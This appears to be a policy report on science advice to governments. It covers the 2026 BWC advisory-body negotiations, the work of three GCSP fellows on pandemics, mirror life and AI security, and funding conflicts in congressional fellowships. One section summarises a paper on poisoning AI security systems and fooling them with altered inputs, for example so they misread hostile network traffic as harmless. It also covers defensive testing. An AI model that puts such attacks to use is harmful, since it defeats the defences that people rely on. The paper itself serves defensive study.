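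A dispute in August 2026 shows how experts and states divide their roles. Russia, Iran and Cuba wanted the experts' advice to go to the review conference, which meets every five years. The British delegate replied that holding five annual reports for the conference would seriously undermine advice about emerging science, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a machine-generated transcript. The United States proposed annual reports to the yearly meeting of members, but Russia objected because states were still arguing over that meeting's powers. The next day, a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise in which the Review Group would report to member states every year and the review conference would receive a compilation.

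A biologist could have strengthened the British argument by listing what had changed in the field since 2021. But no scientific finding could settle which meeting should receive a report, because that choice was political. Other obstacles that afternoon had even less to do with science. Russia refused to approve several paragraphs on the advisory body until other delegations approved an unrelated paragraph elsewhere in the draft. Many delegations wanted the experts to reflect "equitable geographical representation" and gender balance, but the United States wanted neither phrase.

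By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed on most of the advisory body's design, including its topics, its reports and the make-up of its smaller committee. They had not settled when it would need consensus or how much power the yearly meeting would have over it. CBW Events reported that they had not agreed on the wording about geography and gender either.

The advisory body therefore does not exist yet. The working group's last five days of negotiation begin on 7 December 2026, and even if delegates adopt the report, the 2027 review conference has to approve the new body. Meyer has warned that some measures could wait until the following conference, in 2032, unless the group writes them so that the 2027 conference can put them into effect at once. Some delegates, speaking for themselves, have already wondered whether another forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes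 the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Countries could use it to organize scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks, and it has no clause on trade and cooperation for them to argue about.

### Did experts change what states wanted?

Political scientists have two theories about such cases. The older one comes from *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opened a journal issue on "epistemic communities". These are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Officials turn to them when they face a complex problem and are unsure what to do. By explaining causes and effects, the experts can change what governments think their interests are. Their influence lasts longest when they help to create an institution that carries on their way of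 thinking.

The BWC case partly fits Haas's theory. Researchers at UNIDIR, the science academies and the International Science Council broadly agreed that the convention needed regular scientific advice, and they pressed for a permanent institution to provide it. Many delegates were unsure how such advice works. But the theory also requires experts to change how governments see their interests, and there is little sign that this happened. States had been asking for a better review of science for four decades. The objections that remained in 2026 concerned control, money and representation, and governments already had firm views on these.

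This is also only one case. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities looks at groups of scientists and at single examples, which makes it hard to know how often experts have this effect.

David Guston's theory is about boundary organisations rather than networks. These organisations work between science and politics and answer to both. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) suggests that they help useful knowledge pass between the two because they have incentives from each side and produce something for each. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) places them alongside "boundary objects", which people on both sides can use, such as a shared map or a set of options.

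UNIDIR gets much of its money from governments and works within the UN, but its researchers publish under their own names and use ordinary research methods. In 2021 they asked experts what works and states what they would accept. The resulting options gave both groups something to discuss, and the 2025 draft has the same basic structure that UNIDIR suggested. That doesn't prove delegates took it from UNIDIR, since a mixed body is an obvious compromise when some states want a small group and others want everyone included.

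The advisory body would itself be a boundary organisation, and much of the 2026 argument was about how far it should answer to governments. For example, delegates discussed who should choose a replacement when an expert leaves. If the expert's government chooses, the seat starts to look like a diplomatic post. Many delegations preferred to let the body's chair choose.

GCSP only partly fits Guston's description. Its fellows are accountable to their universities and, more loosely, to GCSP, but no delegation can assign them a question or complain if the answer is late. If GCSP let a few missions choose some of the fellows' topics, the fellows would have a clearer reason to produce work diplomats can use.

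A sceptic would say that both theories give experts too much credit, because governments choose the experts who agree with them. Adler (1992) offers some support in a study of American arms control specialists. The US government based its talks with the Soviet Union on their ideas, which led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But the specialists were several factions with common opponents, and political selection determined which of their ideas survived. When a dispute is mainly about values, each side can usually find a qualified person to support it. Experts also cannot force governments to make a decision. After the autonomous weapons talks in November 2026, the machine learning researcher Max Tegmark protested that states had agreed only to keep talking, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

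Governments can select only from ideas that someone has worked out. The American specialists had developed theirs before officials needed them, and UNIDIR had published its mixed model a year before the 2022 conference. Experts can therefore widen or narrow the options even when they cannot make the decision. It is also harder for officials to quote a report selectively when every government receives it. At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers from other advisory bodies recommended recording disagreements openly in the final text (UNIDIR, 2026). After a private briefing, an official can repeat only the convenient parts without anyone else knowing, so fellows who brief delegations privately should also publish their main points.

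The sceptic is mostly right about the last stage of a negotiation and less so about the first, but selection can also happen early. Under the 2025 draft, the review conference would choose the advisory body's broad themes by consensus, so one government could keep an awkward subject off the list for five years, from 2027 to 2032. Several delegates tried in February to delete the words "by consensus". The rule matters because the subject is so broad. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that biological threats now include risks from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel.

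### Other channels for expertise

Governments can also get advice on AI from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and write a yearly assessment of existing research that does not recommend policies. Unlike a single fellow, they can correct one another's blind spots, and small missions receive the same report as large ones. The panel's mandate from governments also makes its findings harder to dismiss as one expert's opinion.

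When a delegate has an urgent question during a negotiation, calling a fellow who knows the draft is more useful than consulting a yearly report. Fellowships can also prepare people on both sides for the panel's work. The Simon Institute did this when it advised on the panel's design and ran workshops for the diplomats negotiating it.

Side events let experts speak to delegates during a negotiation. On 20 and 21 August 2026, UNIDIR and the BWC's support office held two. At one, researchers from King's College London and VERTIC, a British organisation that works on treaty verification, presented an analysis of how someone might acquire a biological weapon. They had listed the visible signs at each step, then checked which signs members' existing voluntary declarations would reveal, and found important gaps. Negotiators need this sort of detail to weigh an inspection scheme's benefits against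 its drawbacks. But delegates were also negotiating in parallel small groups on those days, so the smallest delegations, which most needed the help, would have found it hardest to attend.

GCSP used a similar method in its panels on military AI at the REAIM conferences on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The conferences invite governments to endorse non-binding political declarations, so they are a reasonable place to raise a subject such as swarms before governments have fixed their positions.

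A panel works best as an introduction that a fellow can follow up later in Geneva. After a panel, GCSP could write to the officials who attended and offer each a conversation with a fellow.

If states create the BWC's advisory body, former fellows would have a more formal way to advise diplomats. More than 180 governments could each nominate an expert to the Review Group, and many have no obvious candidate who knows both biology and disarmament. The Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship has been training such people, although some may need several more years of research before a government would nominate them.

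### Who is missing

All ten Polymath fellows held posts in the United States or western Europe. The programme's design may partly explain this. If the fellowship pays for only about an eighth of a professor's time, the fellow needs an employer that can afford the rest. The fellow also needs the right to travel to Switzerland at short notice. GCSP could offer the same money on different terms in the many countries where $20,000 a year would cover a much larger share of a scientist's salary. A fellow there could spend several days a month on the programme instead of a few hours a week.

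Including more regions would also make the advice easier to use. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, find that to connect research with decisions, information must be relevant to the person deciding, scientifically credible and legitimate, which roughly means that people regard the process behind it as fair. Even if an American biologist's advice on controlling the sale of DNA equipment is excellent, a delegate from a country that wants to make its own vaccines may suspect that nobody considered how the controls would burden that country.

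Governments take geographical balance among experts seriously. In August, Niger objected to a phrase that would have made it a goal for the advisory body's membership, and asked that it be required instead. Many delegations agreed. Travel funding from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union helped 33 experts from developing countries attend that session. GCSP has appointed fewer than a third as many fellows since 2021, though its programme lasts two years and the travel funding covered one meeting.

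Rival powers are harder to include. The 2025 Youth for Biosecurity group had a fellow from China, but none from Iran or Russia, the two states that have raised objections in recent BWC sessions. No Polymath fellow has worked in any of the three countries. REAIM's Dutch hosts also did not invite Russia in 2023, and China did not endorse the document from Seoul. Experts who meet only officials from friendly governments may write proposals that those officials support but a single absent government blocks.

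A Russian or Chinese fellow would not necessarily change policy at home and might be unable to speak freely. Western universities would worry about sharing sensitive methods, and some colleagues would suspect the fellow of reporting to a security service. The Pugwash conferences faced the same suspicions during the Cold War and still gave scientists from hostile blocs a way to test ideas. Laboratory safety would be a sensible first subject, because every government wants to prevent accidents and nobody would have to reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous. UNIDIR may be a better host than GCSP, because it is part of the UN, to which all these states belong.

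## What became of three fellows' work on pandemics, mirror life and AI security

Kevin Esvelt and Kate Adamala, who successively held the Polymath Initiative's synthetic biology position, each helped bring a new danger to policymakers' attention. Judging by public records, the fellowship deserves little credit for either success. Esvelt made his case to the US Congress eleven months before GCSP published it, and other organisations ran and funded the warning about mirror life that Adamala co-wrote. Sandra Scott-Hayward's GCSP paper on AI security has had no visible effect on policy.

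To credit a fellowship with a policy effect, an evaluator has to ask whether the effect came after the fellowship began, whether a document or witness connects the two, and whether the effect would have happened anyway. Timing is easy to check but proves little, because a busy scientist does many things in two years. A documented link is better evidence, though it often connects the policy to the fellow rather than to the fellowship. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the fellowship, so the best guide is usually what the fellow was doing before the appointment.

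### Delay, detect, defend

When Esvelt (2022) wrote *Delay, Detect, Defend*, no one had publicly identified a virus that would credibly start a new pandemic, but several research projects were trying to. Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could already make a virus from its published genetic sequence. He argued that as soon as researchers announced a convincing candidate, thousands of people would have access to a weapon that could kill more people than a nuclear bomb.

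Very few of the people who could get hold of a dangerous virus would want to use it. States and most extremist groups want power over others, so threats of punishment can deter them. Esvelt worries most about "zealots", who want mass death for its own sake and whom nobody can deter. His plan therefore has to work even if a zealot gets hold of such a virus.

His first line of defence is delay. Governments would stop funding experiments whose main result is to show that a virus could cause a pandemic, and would ban them worldwide through a treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban. Research institutions would be liable for catastrophes their work made possible and would have to buy insurance, so that professional risk analysts would price the danger. Companies that make custom DNA would have to check every order for hazards. Members of an industry group already do this voluntarily, but Esvelt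 put their share of the market at about 80 per cent.

The treaty would need less inspection than a stronger BWC. A government or terrorist group could easily fake results showing that it had a pandemic virus, so nobody would believe the claim without independent tests. Esvelt concludes that the treaty only has to stop reputable scientists who haven't thought about security.

Health agencies usually test for known pathogens, so they could miss a new or disguised one. To detect such threats, Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft and looking for any sequence that rapidly becomes more common. Every pandemic has to spread, so this pattern would reveal an unknown virus as well as a familiar one. He thought that a basic global system might cost as little as tens of millions of dollars a year, and that one covering all 328 official entry points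 to the United States would cost less than a billion.

The last line, defence, relies more on blocking infection than on vaccines. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its sequencing. Governments were then aiming to have a new vaccine ready in 100 days, with most of the manufacturing and distribution still to come. Esvelt wants comfortable, highly protective respirators for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care, who make up roughly a tenth of the US population. He also wants buildings to install a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears not to harm people. That technology was far from ready, because there were few safety studies and the most promising lamps had to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete on price.

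Eleven months later, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, including Esvelt, published *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), which describes how a pandemic could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a very deadly and contagious disease kills essential workers or frightens them into staying at home. Supplies of food and water fail, people go out to look for them, and the disease spreads further. Fear could cause this collapse even while case numbers were falling. The paper proposes that governments list essential workers in advance and stockpile respirators for them, ideally at about $200 each, the cost of a year's disposable masks.

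A Stealth pandemic spreads with few symptoms and causes severe illness years later. Protective equipment helps only if people believe there is a threat. Gopal and colleagues point out that elected politicians would have to order expensive, divisive measures while nobody was in hospital, to prevent harm that might appear after they had left office. They propose recruiting respected scientists and doctors in advance to examine the evidence within days and explain it to governments and the public. A biologist could well get an idea like this from officials in Geneva, but the paper does not give its source.

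### What critics can dispute

Esvelt calculates that identifying pandemic viruses would kill a hundred people for every one it saved. Animals carry more than a hundred times as many of these viruses as cause severe pandemics in a century, so any one that researchers identify has less than a 1 per cent chance of starting a natural pandemic in the next hundred years. Esvelt assumes a 1 per cent chance each year that someone will release that virus deliberately, or about one release per century.

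Esvelt calls that 1 per cent conservative, but admits that the number of zealots and their chances of success are hard to quantify. The estimate rests on a few historical cases, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist among its members. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, the research would cause about as many deaths as it prevented. So Esvelt could have overestimated the danger fiftyfold and still be right that the research does more harm than good, provided he has counted its benefits correctly.

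Supporters of virus hunting would object that knowing which animal viruses threaten people tells vaccine developers where to start. Esvelt replies that the experiments he wants to stop only measure a virus's ability to cause a pandemic, and that vaccine research can go on without them. His reply is stronger for vaccines against a virus already spreading in people than for vaccines prepared in advance, because developers can't prepare one for every virus in nature.

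Another objection is that written instructions do not make someone competent in a laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff, and its biological attacks still failed. Esvelt answers that scientists now publish protocols meant to replace hands-on experience, and that a typical new technique takes about five years to spread from leading laboratories to undergraduates. The hardest techniques may take longer, however, and one difficult step can be enough to stop an attacker.

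He is least convincing on cost. He writes that the policies for delay would cost governments nothing and barely slow science, but someone would have to pay for security reviewers, insurance and screening systems. Getting countries to agree would be even harder. The BWC encourages the fullest possible exchange of information, and a treaty limiting what biologists may discover and publish would reopen its members' old dispute over trade.

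Delay can only postpone the danger. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that controversy helps scientists publish in top journals, so they have an incentive to test whether a supposed threat is real. He thought it very likely that people would eventually learn how to make agents that could bring down today's civilisation. Even some of his supporters think delay has mostly failed so far, while detection has made real progress.

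### Who took up Esvelt's proposals

The clearest adopter is SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt helped to found. Its *Find out more* describes the GCSP paper as setting out the organisation's founding framework. Esvelt was also building parts of the plan. According to Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, a 2022 podcast interview, he helped to found SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which works on detection.

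The paper also reached people outside his circle. MIT News notes that Kelsey Piper covered it for Vox as a roadmap for preparing for the next pandemic. A submission to Australia's inquiry into its COVID-19 response drew on GCSP's work, but neither the article nor the submission is a government decision.

Some government decisions match what Esvelt wanted. In 2023 the US foreign aid agency, USAID, ended a programme that searched for dangerous animal viruses. President Biden's order on AI that October led to rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of those rules. SecureBio tried to influence how officials carried out Biden's order by sending recommendations on AI and biosecurity to NIST, the US standards institute. But officials had already decided to act, and many others had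 been asking for DNA screening for years. No government appears to have adopted the test-ban treaty or compulsory insurance against catastrophe.

Any of these decisions would be easier to credit to Esvelt than to his fellowship. Esvelt (2021) testified to a committee of the House of Representatives on 8 December 2021, the day after GCSP presented the Polymath Initiative to the public. He told members that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had access to a credible pandemic weapon, that thousands of people probably soon would, and that governments could delay or prevent this. The 2022 paper makes the same case at greater length. Esvelt had been a fellow for about seven months when he testified, so GCSP could have influenced him, but his invention of a powerful genetic technology gave Congress a better reason to invite him than the fellowship did. He also discussed the treaty with the podcast's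 hosts, Moorhouse and Righetti (2022).

GCSP did give Esvelt somewhere to publish. Few scientific journals would print a paper of more than forty pages that covers insurance law, ceiling lamps and the monitoring of extremists. Jean-Marc Rickli commented on the draft, and SecureBio still refers readers to the paper. Without GCSP, Esvelt would probably have published a similar plan elsewhere, perhaps through SecureBio, though GCSP's links to 54 governments may have made the plan look less like one scientist's campaign.

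Other organisations can also claim some credit for the 2023 paper. Its acknowledgements list financial support from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and the investor Reid Hoffman. The lead author, Anjali Gopal, had also held biosecurity fellowships at Johns Hopkins University and the Council on Strategic Risks. All three fellowship programmes could list the paper among their current or former fellows' achievements, so a donor who added up their reports might count it three times.

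### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because every part would have to reverse at once.

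In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. James Smith, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours to think of an immune receptor as a right-handed glove, which does not fit a left hand properly. A mirror bacterium might therefore grow in a person, an animal or a plant without triggering a normal immune response. It could feed on nutrients that have no left or right form, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

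The 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and wrote that most of them had doubted the danger at first. They also argued that safeguards would not solve the problem, because accidents happen even in secure laboratories and someone could later remove any weakness that scientists built into the organism.

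They proposed that nobody make a mirror organism, that funders refuse to pay for attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few key components. Most work on individual mirror molecules would continue without new restrictions, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make long-lasting medicines.

The message was harder to dismiss because some of the authors were giving up their own plans. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that Michael Kay, another author, had once hoped to create mirror life too. A 300-page technical report accompanied the article, so other scientists could check the reasoning in detail.

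### Who organised it and who paid

The work began two years before the Polymath Initiative existed. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, including work on this question. Other scientists at a workshop that year, however, recommended that the US National Science Foundation pay for early steps towards mirror bacteria, according to Readwise's copy of the article.

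The warning came from a working group in 2024. Its chairs were the biologists John Glass and Jack Szostak, according to the acknowledgements in the manuscript *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported the group with staff and money. The fund's backers included Open Philanthropy, the businessman Patrick Collison, and the Packard and Moore foundations. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a further grant for dialogues led by scientists. Open Philanthropy also contributed staff and paid Esvelt and three others for work on the article or the report.

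The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor the staff involved received funding for the research, and it lists Smith and Sebastian Oehm as key staff. This is hard to reconcile with the manuscript, which names both among those whom the fund and Open Philanthropy paid. The money may have reached them through another employer, but the institute does not explain the discrepancy.

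Adamala's name comes first on the article only because the authors are listed alphabetically. Jaspreet Pannu led the writing, and a core group of six, not including Adamala, revised the drafts. Adamala and Esvelt did help write the technical report. Anyone who sees "Adamala et al." on GCSP's publication list could easily think a Polymath fellow led the project.

GCSP lists both documents among the initiative's publications. But the manuscript's acknowledgements do not mention GCSP, and the two fellows give only their American universities as affiliations. Adamala co-wrote the warning, which came out during her fellowship, but nothing public links it to the fellowship itself. The project had other leaders, other funding and 36 other authors, so it would almost certainly have gone ahead without GCSP.

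The fellowship may have helped more with what Adamala wrote next. In February 2025 Rice University published a paper by Adamala, Smith, Glass and others on protecting the benefits of synthetic cell research. That August Adamala and Liyam Chitayat published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which many diplomats read. GCSP tries to teach scientists to write for this audience, so the fellowship is more likely to have influenced the essay than the *Science* article. The Rice paper is weaker evidence of the fellowship's influence, since three of her co-authors had also co-written the mirror life article.

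### From a warning to official advice

Most of the response in 2025 consisted of meetings. Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno held one on safety and security that drew more than 125 participants, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The US National Institutes of Health and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported it. Participants talked more about how rules and public debate could keep up with the science than about whether anyone should ever do such work.

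On 29 September the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on mirror-image biology. Smith's slides for the event, *Opening remarks* (2025), showed that the idea of the danger was much older than the working group. A letter in *Science* had raised it in 1992 and an article in *WIRED* in 2010, but neither led to a thorough study. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which advises governments but cannot bind them, went further than the workshop and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life.

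Some scientists thought all this premature or too broad. Scientific American's report includes dissent from Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin. At a later meeting, researchers argued against sweeping bans because doctors already use drugs based on mirror chemistry, such as etelcalcetide. The scientists who issued the warning had tried to meet that concern by proposing no limits on most work with mirror molecules. They still have to persuade chemists that regulators will keep to such a fine distinction, and that controls on components won't spread to useful research.

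Experts also disagree about how soon someone could build mirror bacteria. Two of the authors, looking back in Think Global Health, estimated that it would take 10 to 30 years. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts agree, but quotes the Harvard geneticist George Church, another author, as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. Smith warned that the usual estimates do not allow for AI speeding up the research. A long wait gives governments time to write careful rules but also an excuse to delay.

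So far, the warning has probably changed scientists' behaviour more than it has changed the law. Smith told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life had joined the discussion and was calling for nobody to make it. He runs the fund that supports the campaign and may have missed quieter dissenters. If he is even mostly right, persuading researchers to abandon a goal before it was within reach is a considerable achievement. GCSP hopes its fellows will do the same in their own fields, although here the working group seems to have done the persuading.

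### AI that guards other systems

Organisations use AI to detect network intruders, recognise faces at entrances and, increasingly, identify military targets. In *Securing AI-based Security Systems*, Scott-Hayward (2022) explains that attackers can fool these systems in ways that older software did not allow. They can corrupt the data from which a system learns, an attack known as poisoning. They can also make small changes to a trained system's input, so that it mistakes a train for a duck or hostile network traffic for harmless traffic. The victim may not notice for some time, because the system that should raise the alarm has itself failed.

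Developers can make a system more robust by training it on examples of such attacks, but Scott-Hayward found that they did so inconsistently. She recommended standard tests, and wanted evidence of this testing to be a minimum requirement for accepting any AI-based security system. She acknowledged that a system trained on known attacks may still miss a new kind, and that a test made up of known attacks will not reveal this weakness.

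A search for the paper's title returns GCSP's own pages but no policy document that cites it. Officials may still have used it without saying so. GCSP had an obvious way to show it to them, because Rickli represents GCSP in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Scott-Hayward discusses that group, whose delegates need to know that an attacker could make a weapon choose the wrong target. But there is no public evidence that the paper played a part in their talks.

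It would be easy to credit Scott-Hayward's paper by mistake with influencing the European Union's AI Act. The act became law in 2024, two years after the paper, and requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against poisoned data and deceptive inputs, which is close to what Scott-Hayward wanted. But the European Commission had included very similar wording in its draft of April 2021, a month before GCSP launched the Polymath Initiative. In December 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency also suggested training systems on examples of attacks, in a report that Scott-Hayward cites.

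Scott-Hayward may have had more influence as a teacher. She directs a centre for cybersecurity education at Queen's University Belfast, and the paper urges universities to teach computing students about the social and legal effects of AI as well as the technology. If her courses changed because of what she learned in Geneva, hundreds of future engineers could benefit even if no government cites her. GCSP could check whether they did by asking her for course outlines from before and after the fellowship.

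The contrast with Esvelt has a lot to do with what happened after publication. Esvelt had a nonprofit to promote his plan, colleagues to send recommendations to a government agency, and a journalist who wrote about it. Scott-Hayward's advice was more modest and easier to carry out, but someone needed to take it to the officials who buy security systems. A fellowship that ends its support at publication will mostly help fellows who already have people to take their work to officials.

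### How the three cases compare

| Work | Did an effect follow? | Is there a documented link? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esvelt's pandemic papers | Yes: SecureBio adopted the framework, and some US policies later matched parts of it | SecureBio cites the GCSP paper; none found for the US policies | Probably, since he had already made the case to Congress |
| The mirror life warning | Yes: meetings, official advice and a change of mind among scientists | To Adamala and Esvelt as authors, but not to GCSP | Almost certainly, since others led and funded it |
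| Scott-Hayward's AI security paper | None found in policy | None found | The closest match, in the EU's AI Act, was already in draft |

GCSP might still have contributed to the work on mirror life in a way that public records don't show. Esvelt was studying mirror life before he became a fellow, Adamala took over his position in 2023, and by the end of 2024 both had helped to write the technical report. If they met through GCSP, the fellowship may have helped bring in Adamala, who had once wanted to build mirror cells. But Esvelt may have already known her and suggested her to GCSP, in which case their connection led to her fellowship. Either of them could confirm how they met.

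## Funding and conflicts of interest

Private donors pay for most of the fellowships described so far, including many that place fellows in government offices. These donors usually care about the subject the fellow works on, so foundations that fear engineered pandemics or advanced AI fund fellows who work on those risks. American law permits such funding within limits, but since 2023 journalists, a watchdog group and a senator have argued that it gives donors improper influence over policy.

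### Why offices accept outside money

Congress has lost much of the expertise it once paid for. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and House offices had 3,040 fewer staff in 2015 than in 1979, according to Brookings Institution figures in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild its technical staff.

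A congressional office with a technical question may have to ask a company. Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) reports that TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, did this over a cybersecurity bill when he was a congressional aide, and that it made him "deeply uncomfortable". Companies are still eager to give such help, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts Meta's lobbying spending in 2025 at $26 million and Google's at $16.5 million.

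A fellow with an outside salary costs the office nothing, so even people who dislike the arrangement use it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that more money for staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon has said he hopes fellowships will one day be unnecessary. Irwin (2026) reports in Transformer that Representative Nathaniel Moran is recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff, which is a small step in that direction. He appears to be the first House member to hire someone directly to work only on AI.

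### Which rules apply

News reports usually name the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) as the law that makes these posts possible. It lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits for up to two years without the normal hiring process, according to Partnership for Public Service (2022). A nonprofit can qualify if one of its main functions is offering governments advice, research or education. Each agency decides which organisations qualify, according to OPM, the government's personnel office. Sometimes the lending organisation pays the salary and sometimes the agency reimburses it, so an IPA post does not always involve private money.

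The act probably does not cover fellows in Congress, though. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) applies it to them, as do Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) and, later, the Washington Examiner. But the definition of a federal agency in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the long-closed Office of Technology Assessment. It does not mention the offices of members or committees. OPM may add "similar agencies", but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress, and both chambers have their own rules for fellows with outside pay.

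Those rules start from a ban on private subsidies for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) reprints a 1990 letter explaining the ban's origin. In 1977, a House commission concluded that neither companies nor anyone else should pay for the House's business, and called for a "wall" between official and private money. Fellowships are an exception because they are supposed to educate the fellow.

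The Senate makes the same exception. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* requires the supervising senator to decide that a programme mainly benefits the fellow's education. The supervisor must also report publicly who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. Fellows who stay more than 60 days and earn above a threshold ($150,160 in 2025) must also file a personal financial disclosure. A Horizon fellow earning $130,000 would be below the threshold, and a senior fellow earning $190,000 would be above it.

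The Senate's rule on conflicts is harder to apply because the committee's guidance gives two versions. In the narrow version, a fellow whose money comes mainly from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The broad version extends this to any outside entity that funds the programme. If a foundation's wish to reduce a risk counts as an interest, the broad version could bar many AI fellows from working on AI. If only financial interests count, most foundations have none, though those that hold shares in AI companies do. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reports any ruling by the committee on Horizon's fellows.

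House members may not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. The manual allows a pharmaceutical company to keep paying a scientist who spends a year with the Science Committee, provided she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. But the House Ethics Committee concedes that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ. When Stretton urged the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rules in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, the House kept no records on fellows.

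Tim Stretton, who works for POGO, says the programmes exist to educate fellows, not to provide free labour. This is his response to the question of what use an expert is if she can't work on her own field. He is right about the rules, but hardly anyone defends the fellowships that way. Horizon, TechCongress and the offices that take their fellows all talk about the expertise that Congress lacks.

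### What Politico reported about Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In its announcement, it called the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship". Ten of the 15 fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate.

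By the time of the article, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also reported that the funder, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. One Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board and another was married to its president.

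Stretton told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. He described the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress. That description is loose because Open Philanthropy is not a company, although its main donor did own part of an AI company.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more troubled by the use of an intermediary. He thought it suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies, and he wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

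Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the funder's priorities. She feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from what AI systems were already doing, such as repeating biases, spreading misinformation and weakening privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the few companies that could afford to comply.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that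 other groups, including TechCongress and AAAS, also fund technology fellows.

Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page on the fellowship no longer included the wording about shared interests. That wording was not a test of belief, so Zwetsloot's statement about screening may well be true. But such an invitation affects who applies, and a programme can end up with like-minded fellows without rejecting anyone for their views.

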